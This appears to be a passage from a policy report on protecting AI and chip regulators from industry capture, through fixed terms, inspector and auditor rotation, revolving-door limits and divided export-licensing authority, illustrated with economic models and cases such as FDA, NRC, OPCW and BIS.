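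The federal AI bills follow much the same pattern. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the director of its AI centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A department head who appoints an official can normally dismiss them too. The Supreme Court has previously let Congress protect some of these junior officers from dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the 2026 ruling puts this in doubt. Even if that protection survives, a director who set policy for a whole industry would be unlikely to qualify for it.

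Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, one of three December proposals for a Commerce Department regulator, would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. The secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, so the decision would be political both formally and in practice. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "strong government oversight and due process" but sets out no term of office or grounds for dismissal for the regulator's head.

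The EU's AI Office is also part of a larger political body, the European Commission. A Commission official runs the office, and the commissioners make the major decisions, including fines. Commissioners serve five-year terms that all end together, so a new Commission can change direction at once. They can be reappointed, which gives them a reason to please the national governments that nominate them. But a government can't simply recall its commissioner, and the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments.

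EU law can protect regulators in ways that American law no longer can. In 2012 Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner more than two years before his term ended, and gave the work to a new authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this violated the independence EU law guarantees such officials. The EU could give the head of a separate AI agency a long single term with similar protection, though EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency.

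### Who does the capturing

The history of *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that protected commissioners from removal for 91 years, suggests that such protection does not guarantee independence from industry. The case arose after President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the trade commission in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the commission had investigated, as Justice Gorsuch recounts in his concurring opinion in Slaughter's case.

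Political parties also adapt when officials are protected from dismissal. For *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely governments were to appoint people with ties to a governing party. A government that can't dismiss an official later has more reason to choose a loyal one at the start.

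Each device thus takes influence from one group and gives some of it to another. At BIS a chip maker needs to persuade only the Under Secretary or the president, while on a protected board of five it would need to persuade three members. But any protected member it won over would be useful to it for years. A ban on reappointment reduces the president's influence over an official and increases that of future employers, so it should come with limits on the jobs the official can take afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban, which covers officials who reported nothing damaging, would be hard to apply to an agency head who mostly sets policy. A plain two-year ban on working for regulated firms would be easier to enforce, though it would probably deter some good candidates.

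Fixed terms would help most where an industry gains influence through long acquaintance with the people in charge. At BIS, where other offices make many of the major decisions, a fixed term would add little beyond a regular Senate vote.

A panel that reviews thresholds or audits the regulator has a better claim to independence than BIS, because it would advise rather than decide. If the panel had five members serving single ten-year terms, with one leaving every two years, a one-term president could appoint only two of them, if the courts upheld the members' protection from removal. Some members' technical knowledge would be out of date well before they left, so the panel would need current specialists on its staff.

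## Rotating inspectors, auditors and supervising agencies

Fixed terms mostly affect the few people who run a regulator. The inspectors who visit sites and the officers who read licence applications deal with firms much more often and may do so for decades. Rotation moves them to other firms or sites on a schedule but keeps them in the agency. Governments also rotate private auditors and sometimes have agencies take turns supervising the same firm.

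### How long one inspector should stay

In Laffont and Tirole's supervisor model, an official stays honest only if the reward for reporting is at least k × D, where k is the share of a favour's value that reaches the official and D is what the firm has at stake. Rotation lowers k, which tends to rise over a long relationship. But a new inspector doesn't know the site, so even an honest one may miss violations.

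In a hypothetical example, reporting a violation is worth $100,000 to a datacenter inspector in better career prospects. The operator's stakes in individual violations are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, and the inspector takes two years to learn the site. The inspector stays honest unless k times the operator's stake is more than $100,000. In the first year k is 1/100, so the stake would have to exceed $10 million. Then k rises to 1/90, 1/80 and so on, reaching 1/40 in the seventh year, when a stake above $4 million is enough.

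| Year at the site | Chance of finding a violation | Chance of reporting it if found | Chance of both | Average since arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 42% | 41.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 38.5% |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | 24% | 36.4% |

The agency does best by moving the inspector after four years. In general, it should keep an inspector in place as long as their chance of finding and reporting a violation in the next year is higher than their yearly average so far.

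How long an inspector should stay depends heavily on how much there is to learn. If all datacenters were alike and an inspector could find 60 percent of violations from the first day, the agency should move inspectors every year. If the chance of finding a violation started at 10 percent and took until the fourth year to reach 60 percent, the best stay would be five years, and the average chance would fall to 31 percent. Rotation therefore reduces detection much more when inspectors learn slowly, but slow learning does not make a long stay much safer.

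A successor who checks old files also gives the current inspector a reason to be honest. If the successor has a chance q of discovering a concealed violation, and discovery would cost the first inspector F, the condition for honesty becomes

reward + q × F ≥ k × D.

With a 30 percent chance of discovery and a penalty worth $500,000, the left side rises from $100,000 to $250,000. The inspector would then stay honest at stakes of up to $10 million, even in the seventh year. The agency gets this benefit only if it keeps good records and gives successors time to read them.

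### Bribes between strangers

In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in offices prone to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with students at the University of Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer a bribe to a player acting as an official. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers (the experiment's currency), and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other players. Accepting a bribe also carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

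When the same pairs played together throughout, firms offered an average bribe of 2.93 talers a round, and officials made the corrupt choice 43.3 percent of the time. When the computer formed new pairs every round, the average bribe fell to 1.65 talers and corrupt choices fell to 14.3 percent. Officials who were offered a bribe were also less likely to make the corrupt choice in return, since they couldn't expect another bribe from the same firm.

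Later experiments found broadly similar results for officials but not for firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, although officials accepted fewer of them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers.

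Two features of Abbink's design make rotation look better than it would in practice. The new official in each round knew as much as the old one, so rotation didn't lose any knowledge. Each firm also met only three different officials, but Abbink deliberately didn't tell the players how small the groups were. In a small licensing office, everyone would know that the same officer would be back soon.

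### Repeat visits to medical device plants

Most regulators worry more about inspectors becoming less thorough than about bribes. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. A bad inspection result reliably predicted a later product recall at first, but became an unreliable predictor as the investigator gained experience of the plant. Regardless of the result, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third.

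INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the operations research association that published the study, reports that rotating inspectors could prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel. If that estimate is right, rotation is very cheap, at about $8,000 per recall prevented. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls.

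The FDA didn't assign its investigators at random, though. If managers tended to send the same person back to troubled plants, repeat visits would be associated with more recalls even if familiarity did no harm. The figure for third visits also rests on a small part of the data, since the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* counts only 171 of them.

Ball and colleagues estimate that sending a different investigator between two visits by the same person would remove the extra risk, so an agency may not need to ban repeat visits altogether. About 73 percent of the repeat visits in their study came directly after the same investigator's previous inspection of the plant. A datacenter regulator could also send someone else in between, then let the first inspector return with some knowledge of the site.

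### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors are usually hired by the firms they audit, a problem that rotation alone can't solve. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants have to pay an audit firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules already required rotation by barring audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29 percent of audit readings falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

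In 2009 the researchers and the regulator began a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

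False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or the repeated readings. It also didn't test rotation separately. But it shows that auditors can lie routinely even under a three-year limit. An auditor who has to leave one plant needs another customer, and a reputation for leniency helps to win one.

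Research on company audits supports a similar warning. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically. Congress required only that the lead partner change every five years. The European Union went further in 2014, generally limiting an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, though member states may allow longer if the company puts the contract out to tender.

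Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, normally after nine years. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors there spent about 17 percent more hours on the first audit, yet the quality of reported earnings was lower in their first three years than later. Both effects come from losing the previous auditor's knowledge of the company. Italy's rule also left the choice of the new auditor to the company. South Korea limits that choice. Since 2020 many listed companies there have picked their own auditor for six years, after which the government assigns one for the next three.

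The AI draft by Obernolte and Trahan is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the trial, because developers would hire their own auditors. Limiting how long an auditor could serve one developer would do little to make auditors more independent, because only a few developers would buy audits and an auditor who was strict with one might find no work with the rest. It would be better for the Commerce Department centre to assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. This would require enough qualified auditors, who would have to keep each developer's trade secrets from its rivals.

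### Agencies that take turns

Banks chartered by an American state have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have usually taken turns examining smaller, healthy banks, so that a bank doesn't face two examinations in the same year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this schedule to compare the two supervisors. The supervisors alternated every 12 or 18 months, so a bank in difficulty couldn't wait for the more lenient one.

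Federal and state supervisors rated banks on the same five-point scale, but federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades between 1996 and 2010 and 45 percent of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Some began adjusting their books shortly before the federal examiners were due.

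Before the change, both supervisors took part in every examination of a bank. Agarwal and colleagues found that having them take turns led to noticeably more lenient supervision. States with unusually lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, but a weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures. The abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that the differences between supervisors "may" make regulation less effective.

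The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. The state supervisors cared more about local employment and had less money and fewer skilled staff. Rotation wouldn't fix either problem, since each new examiner from the same state office would face the same pressures. A state that depends on datacenters for jobs and tax revenue might be similarly lenient with them. If it alternated inspections with a federal agency, an operator could leave its riskiest work for the state's turn.

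Rotating inspectors within one agency is safer than alternating between agencies because the same standard applies to every visit. If two agencies must take turns, they should at least do so only for firms in good standing, as the banking scheme does, and keep the dates secret.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors full-time at American reactors since 1978. Congress worried from the start that they would grow too close to plant staff, and the commission limited how long inspectors could stay. It has changed the limit repeatedly.

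| Period | Longest normal stay at one plant |
|---|---|
| 1978–1981 | Three years |
| 1981–1984 | Five years, with extensions possible from 1982 |
| 1984–1988 | No fixed limit |
| From 1988 | Five years |
| From 1998 | Seven years, at first as a pilot |

Callan (1997), then the commission's executive director for operations, explains most of these changes in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*. The first limit coincided with high mortgage rates, and inspectors lost money each time they had to move. The commission put the average loss at about $7,700 in 1983. Many inspectors quit, so the commission let them stay longer at each plant. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in 1983 that an inspector took one to two years to learn a plant and recommended ending compulsory moves. The commission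 agreed, but it brought back a five-year limit in 1988 because it wanted a fresh look at each plant.

The commission moved to seven years to save money. It expected to save $1.75 million by suspending relocations for two years, and it used the suspension to test a longer stay. Callan thought the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective but gave no measurements. After twenty years of changes, there was good data on vacancies and moving costs but almost none on whether inspectors who stayed longer missed more problems.

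The formal limit may not have mattered much by then, because turnover already produced plenty of rotation. In November 1997 junior residents had been at their current plants for an average of only 1.4 years, and senior residents for 2.1. In the budget year just ended, 39 of about 175 inspectors, more than a fifth, had left the programme. New recruits often went to a plant within six months of joining, before they had finished qualifying.

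The commission also protects objectivity in other ways. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a manual chapter updated in March 2025, doesn't limit how many plants a resident may serve at or how many years someone may work as a resident, but it requires residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Managers observe residents at work and record an assessment of their objectivity every year, looking for hostility to the plant as well as favouritism. At sites that process nuclear fuel, the commission normally plans about three months of overlap between an outgoing resident and the replacement (NRC 2026).

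One of these practices could work against the others. Senior NRC managers visiting a plant must ask its executives for feedback on the agency's work, which gives the plant a regular chance to complain about a strict inspector. The manual requires managers to check whether complaints are valid, but an inspector who wants to avoid trouble may still try not to provoke them.

### The seven-year limit on chemical weapons inspectors

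The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits an employee's total service rather than the time spent at one site. Its member states adopted a seven-year maximum in 1999, and OPCW (2003) set out a policy for applying it. The limit covers nearly all professional staff, including the inspectors who check chemical plants and investigate weapons, but not language specialists.

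A limit on total service deprives the organisation of more expertise than moving people between sites, because those who leave take everything they know with them. If a new inspector takes two years to become fully useful, a seven-year limit means that inspectors spend at least two-sevenths of their working time, or 29 percent, learning. People who join together also have to leave together, so departures can come in waves. In 2023, 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their terms, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Their junior colleagues were poorly prepared to replace them because the pandemic had cut the number of inspections.

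Member states have responded with exceptions. Since 2014 the director-general has been able to rehire former inspectors. Under the 2024 terms, after a break, former inspectors may return for up to three years. They may fill no more than 20 percent of inspector posts, and may be hired only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available. The OPCW acknowledged in 2023 that the limit might prevent its staff from doing their job as well as they could (OPCW, 2023). That November the members allowed up to ten employees to stay for up to three extra years. In March 2025 the OPCW opened up to 20 positions to former staff, who may serve a second seven-year term, normally after at least three years away (OPCW, 2025).

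The OPCW's members could have raised the limit on service to ten years, but they disagreed about its purpose. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) describes wide support for modest changes, but some countries opposed rehiring because it might further disadvantage regions with few staff. The limit regularly frees posts for other nationalities, and countries that gain from this will defend it even if it weakens inspections. The members have given each exception a review date, so they have to debate the policy again every few years.

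An international body for compute would probably face the same pressure to share out posts. It could relieve some of that pressure by limiting senior managers to seven years and letting technical inspectors stay longer while moving them between countries.

### Jobs in industry and waiting periods

Rotation can't stop an official from being lenient in the hope of a job at the firm. The studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers suggest that such hopes can weaken or strengthen enforcement, and research on credit ratings helps to explain the difference. Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that Moody's analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues in general, but not when they rated securities sold by their future employers. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found that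 analysts inflated the ratings of companies that were about to hire them.

An official who hopes for a later job somewhere in the industry can have a reason to show skill, but one who hopes for a job at a firm they are judging has a reason to be lenient. Chip licensing is vulnerable to this leniency because a few companies make most of the advanced chips. Licensing officers who want to stay in the field without joining one of those companies can still work for law firms, consultancies or AI developers.

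American law already restricts what officials may do after leaving office. A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a licence application, that they worked on personally and substantially in office. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. Neither rule stops someone from joining the company the day after leaving office and advising it privately.

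These rules affect behaviour well before anyone leaves. The one-year restriction generally applies above a certain salary, and in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022) Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found unusually many federal employees earning just below it. In the agencies with the most regulatory power and the closest contact with well-paid industries, about a third of the regulators near the threshold seemed to have given up pay rises to avoid the restriction. A waiting period should therefore depend on the work someone did, not their salary.

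Bank examiners have a better rule. Since 2005, a senior examiner who had continuing responsibility for a bank in their last year of service has had to wait a year before working for that bank, but can join a different one immediately. The same rule would suit datacenter inspectors and the officers who handle chip licences. The government would lose fewer good candidates if it paid their salaries during the wait. This would cost less than $200,000 per person.

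People who move from industry into an agency need a waiting period too. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving their former employer for a year, unless the agency gives permission. An agency that needs a former Nvidia employee to help it understand Nvidia's chips will be tempted to give that permission.

### Datacenter inspectors and licensing officers

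BIS doesn't have enough people for much rotation. It had between 500 and 600 employees in the mid-2020s to cover every technology it controls, from chips to aircraft parts. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald reported that one export control officer was responsible for checking buyers across Southeast Asia and Australasia. Moving that officer every four years would leave the region without anyone who knew its resellers. Congress raised the bureau's budget by almost a quarter for 2026, to $235 million, but new staff take time to train.

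AI specialists are even harder to find. Fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs from North American universities took a government job in 2021, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, far less than a leading AI company pays a good engineer. The nuclear commission pays resident inspectors above the normal scale and has offered relocation bonuses of 10 to 25 percent of salary. A datacenter regulator would need to pay more than the commission does, and should still expect many inspectors to leave before any rotation limit applied.

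Most of what licensing officers know concerns chips, buyers and smuggling methods, and it applies equally to applications from Nvidia and AMD. BIS could therefore assign each application at random among qualified officers and lose very little expertise. This would stop a seller from choosing its officer, but the two would still get to know each other. With six qualified officers and the 100 or so applications a year that BIS expected under the H200 rule, each officer would handle about 17, many of them from the same company. BIS could also have a second officer redo a random fifth of the cases without seeing the first decision, much like Gujarat's repeated readings.

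Datacenter inspectors would need to know more about each site, including its layout, its network and how its operator keeps records. They would probably have less to learn than nuclear inspectors, because operators build many datacenters to similar designs. A four-year stay would be a reasonable starting point. With two inspectors per site and one replaced every two years, each site would always have someone with at least two years' experience there. For 40 sites, that means 80 inspectors and 20 moves a year, and a three-month overlap at each move would take the equivalent of five extra full-time staff.

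The regulator should also run the experiment that the nuclear commission never ran. It could randomly assign some inspectors to stays of three years and others to six, then send independent teams to look for violations the inspectors had missed.

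## Dividing authority within one government

Rotation replaces one official with another who still decides alone. A government can also divide a task among several officials or agencies, so a firm that wins over one still has to deal with the rest.

### Why a second regulator can deter capture

In Laffont and Martimort's model of split regulation, each regulator discovers only part of what the government needs to know about a firm. Suppose a chip seller would lose $40 million in profit if the government learned that its buyer was a front for a banned user. A Commerce official has ownership records and a Defense official has an intelligence report, either of which is enough to prove it. As in the earlier supervisor example, the seller spends $20 for each dollar of value that reaches an official. The government rewards whichever official reports first.

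If one official held both documents, the reward would have to be at least $2 million to keep that official honest. With two officials and a reward of $1 million, the seller has to bribe both, and each wants at least $1 million to stay silent. Each bribe costs the seller $20 million, so the two together take all of its $40 million profit. Adding the second official therefore halves the necessary reward, and with four officials it would fall to $500,000. If the seller expects the Defense official to report anyway, the Commerce official's silence is worth nothing to it. An official who refuses to collude thus makes collusion harder for the others, which *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) describes as the main benefit of separation.

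They admit the argument has a serious weakness, because it assumes the regulators won't collude with each other. Two officials acting together would give up only one reward of $1 million, so the seller could bribe both for $20 million and keep half its profit. The reward would have to return to $2 million. A government can make such deals harder by keeping each official unsure of what the other has found. It should also avoid having regulators supervise each other, since they could trade favours.

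Aubert and Laffont also describe Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's argument for giving opposite tasks to different people. If an official's reward depends only on the final decision, an official who has found a good reason to approve a sale has no incentive to look for reasons against it, because finding one could only cancel out the reason already found. If Commerce looks for the benefits of a sale and Defense for the dangers, each has a reason to keep looking.

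### What a second approval costs

*Multiregulation and Development* (2013) distinguishes between approving bad cases and rejecting good ones, following work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose two agencies review 1,000 export licence applications, 50 of them for dangerous sales. Each agency wrongly approves 10 percent of the dangerous sales and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

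| Who decides | Dangerous sales approved | Harmless sales refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agency alone | 5 | 95 |
| Two agencies, and both must approve | 0.5 | 180.5 |
| Two agencies, and either may approve | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Requiring a second approval prevents 4.5 dangerous sales but blocks another 85.5 harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if a dangerous sale does at least 19 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That ratio is plausible for a shipment of leading AI chips to a foreign military laboratory, but not for most older chips. If both agencies rely on the same incomplete file, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second approval will add more delay than protection.

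Dividing authority has other drawbacks. Two agencies need two sets of chip specialists, and the government already has trouble hiring enough for one. If a sale turns out to be a mistake, Commerce can blame Defense for not objecting, and Defense can reply that Commerce was in charge of the application. Dividing authority to prevent capture can also leave outdated rules in place, because each additional agency with a veto makes them harder to change.

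### Separating promotion from safety

In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the commission of playing down its own engineers' doubts about emergency cooling systems. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and transferred its research and promotion work to a new energy agency and its safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

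The new commission opened in January 1975 with much of the old regulatory staff. It was willing to impose costs on the industry, and in March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of errors in their earthquake calculations. Two weeks later, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown. A presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the commission had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and that some of the old promotional attitude survived. The commission then tightened its rules considerably, so the accident probably changed its conduct more than the reorganisation had.

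A later case suggests that the problem never entirely went away, even though the commission no longer had any duty to promote nuclear power. In late 2001 the commission let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run for several weeks past the date by which its staff had wanted an inspection. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about what a shutdown would cost the owner had strongly influenced the delay.

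The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore oil tracts, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected the rigs for safety. Inspectors in one of its Louisiana offices had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from companies, and one had inspected four platforms while negotiating for a job with the company that operated them. The department's inspector general published these findings in May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers. The department then split the service into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue.

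Interior also hired more inspectors, wrote stricter rules for wells and barred inspectors from dealing with recent former employers. Because these changes followed the same disaster as the split, nobody can tell how much the split achieved. In 2016 Congress's audit office found that the new safety bureau was still using outdated policies for investigating accidents, and that its restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight. Neither this break-up nor the nuclear one supports the claim that separation alone makes a regulator strict. Separation removed a conflicting duty, but the staff, the budget and the dependence on industry for information changed much more slowly.

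Congress made a smaller separation in export control in the 1980s, when it made the Commerce Department move licensing out of the division that promotes trade. The two still answer to the same secretary, and the licensing side, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has since taken on promotional work of its own. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists among the bureau's achievements helping to negotiate agreements that let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips. It also credits the bureau's tariff investigations with bringing in hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. BIS describes the security conditions in the chip agreements as strong, but officials who helped make a deal are in an awkward position when they later have to decide whether a licence under it is safe.

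Removing the deal-making from BIS would be cheaper than creating a new export agency and would get most of the benefit. Congress should think harder about where to put a regulator that licenses AI models. All three of the December 2026 proposals would place it in the Commerce Department, which has also run a programme to promote American AI exports since 2025. That would recreate the conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it, which Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission to end.

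### How four departments decide on a licence

Separate agencies can also decide the same case together. The US departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy all take part in export licensing. A 1995 executive order set the procedure, and Congress wrote it into the 2018 export control act, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the think tank CSIS.

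1. BIS has nine days to check an application and, where necessary, refer it to the other departments.
2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, denial or return without action. If a department doesn't answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy. The committee's chair, a Commerce official, hears the others and normally decides alone, without a binding vote.
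4. A department that loses has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority.
5. A further appeal goes to a board of cabinet members, and a final one to the president.

The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting some delays, such as the time BIS spends waiting for an applicant to answer a question.

The order of the steps gives Commerce an advantage. To stop a sale that Commerce wants, Defense has to object on time, lose in the Operating Committee, and then persuade a political appointee to spend time and goodwill on an appeal. Few departments will do that often. The rule on missed deadlines also favours approval. It is reasonable for routine goods, but for leading AI chips the government should require each department's explicit approval.

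BIS handled 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023. It denied 2 percent, as Marine Link reported, and approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It returned most of the rest without a decision. In 2025 it handled about 30,500, taking an average of 62 days, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. BIS points out that the 2025 average is well within the 90-day limit and that the government was shut down for 43 days that year.

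However, some applications can take far longer than the average. If nine-tenths took 40 days and the rest took 260, the average would still be 62. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reports that the bureau was holding routine applications indefinitely instead of resolving them or sending them to the president within 90 days. Transport Topics reported that BIS had suspended all licence processing for months in early 2025.

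Exporters mostly don't blame the number of departments. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), an industry group, 47 percent of companies said the other reviewing agencies followed their procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 30 percent for BIS. The companies surveyed trade with China and benefit from faster licences, but that doesn't explain why they rated BIS worse than Defense or Energy. Staffing is a more likely cause. According to GAO, the part of BIS that handles licences had 218 funded positions in 2024, one more than in 2013. Some staff also told reporters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, micromanaged the bureau.

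GAO's June 2025 review also found problems with the quality of the joint decisions. BIS kept relevant information in several classified and unclassified systems, not all of which the other departments could readily access. Officials from those departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from a licence without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to share the information and to consult before changing conditions. Until it does both, the other departments' review will depend partly on what BIS chooses to show them.

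BIS's annual report doesn't include how many cases went to the Operating Committee or beyond, or which department prevailed. Congress should require BIS to report both. If Defense objected to hundreds of sales a year and almost never appealed, its right of appeal would have very little effect.

### Joint decisions on AI chips

The procedure has recently been under strain. Commerce approved the shipment of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total included 150,000 for Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. Despite these approvals, few H200 chips had reached China by July. The approvals still had to go through an interagency process in which Defense could object.

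*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Kessler sometimes pushed H200 approvals through over other agencies' objections. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) similarly reports that Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns among cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. Neither account establishes whether the objecting agencies appealed. If they appealed and lost, the president's senior officials made a choice they were entitled to make, but if they didn't appeal, the safeguard failed because no one used it.

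A dispute over new restrictions reached the president. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites six sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. It reports that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. At the November meeting, the Treasury, Defense and State secretaries and the US trade representative supported action, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that it would start a trade war with China. After Trump decided, Lutnick proposed to come back with options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the other allegations.

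Commerce released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal. The Treasury had helped write the rule, but its secretary soon said that no more restrictions were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). He therefore seems to have wanted to stop diversion without ending approved sales.

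Other departments can use the licence procedure to contest an approval, but not to make Commerce write a new rule. If the reports are right, one department delayed a control for about six months after the president first approved it. Dividing authority therefore gave some protection against loose licences but made tighter rules easier to block.

The Entity List of restricted foreign buyers has a better voting rule. A committee of the same four departments, joined by the Treasury in some cases, adds an organisation by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. Commerce can't veto an addition by itself, but it chairs the committee and publishes the results, so it may still be able to slow an addition down.

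### What arms sales suggest about review by Congress

Congress has reviewed major arms sales under the Arms Export Control Act since 1976. The administration must notify Congress 30 days before approving a large sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. At first, the two chambers could block a sale by passing a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. After the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

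Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has stopped an arms sale, according to Khawam. The closest attempt was in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the portable Stinger missiles from the package, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes.

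The 1986 sale shows why counting blocked sales understates Congress's influence, most of which comes before the formal notice. The State Department tells the relevant committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before that notice, and their staff can ask for classified briefings. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a hold, the department generally waits and negotiates. Members of Congress held up the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey in this way for more than two years, until Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO in January 2024. But a hold has no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

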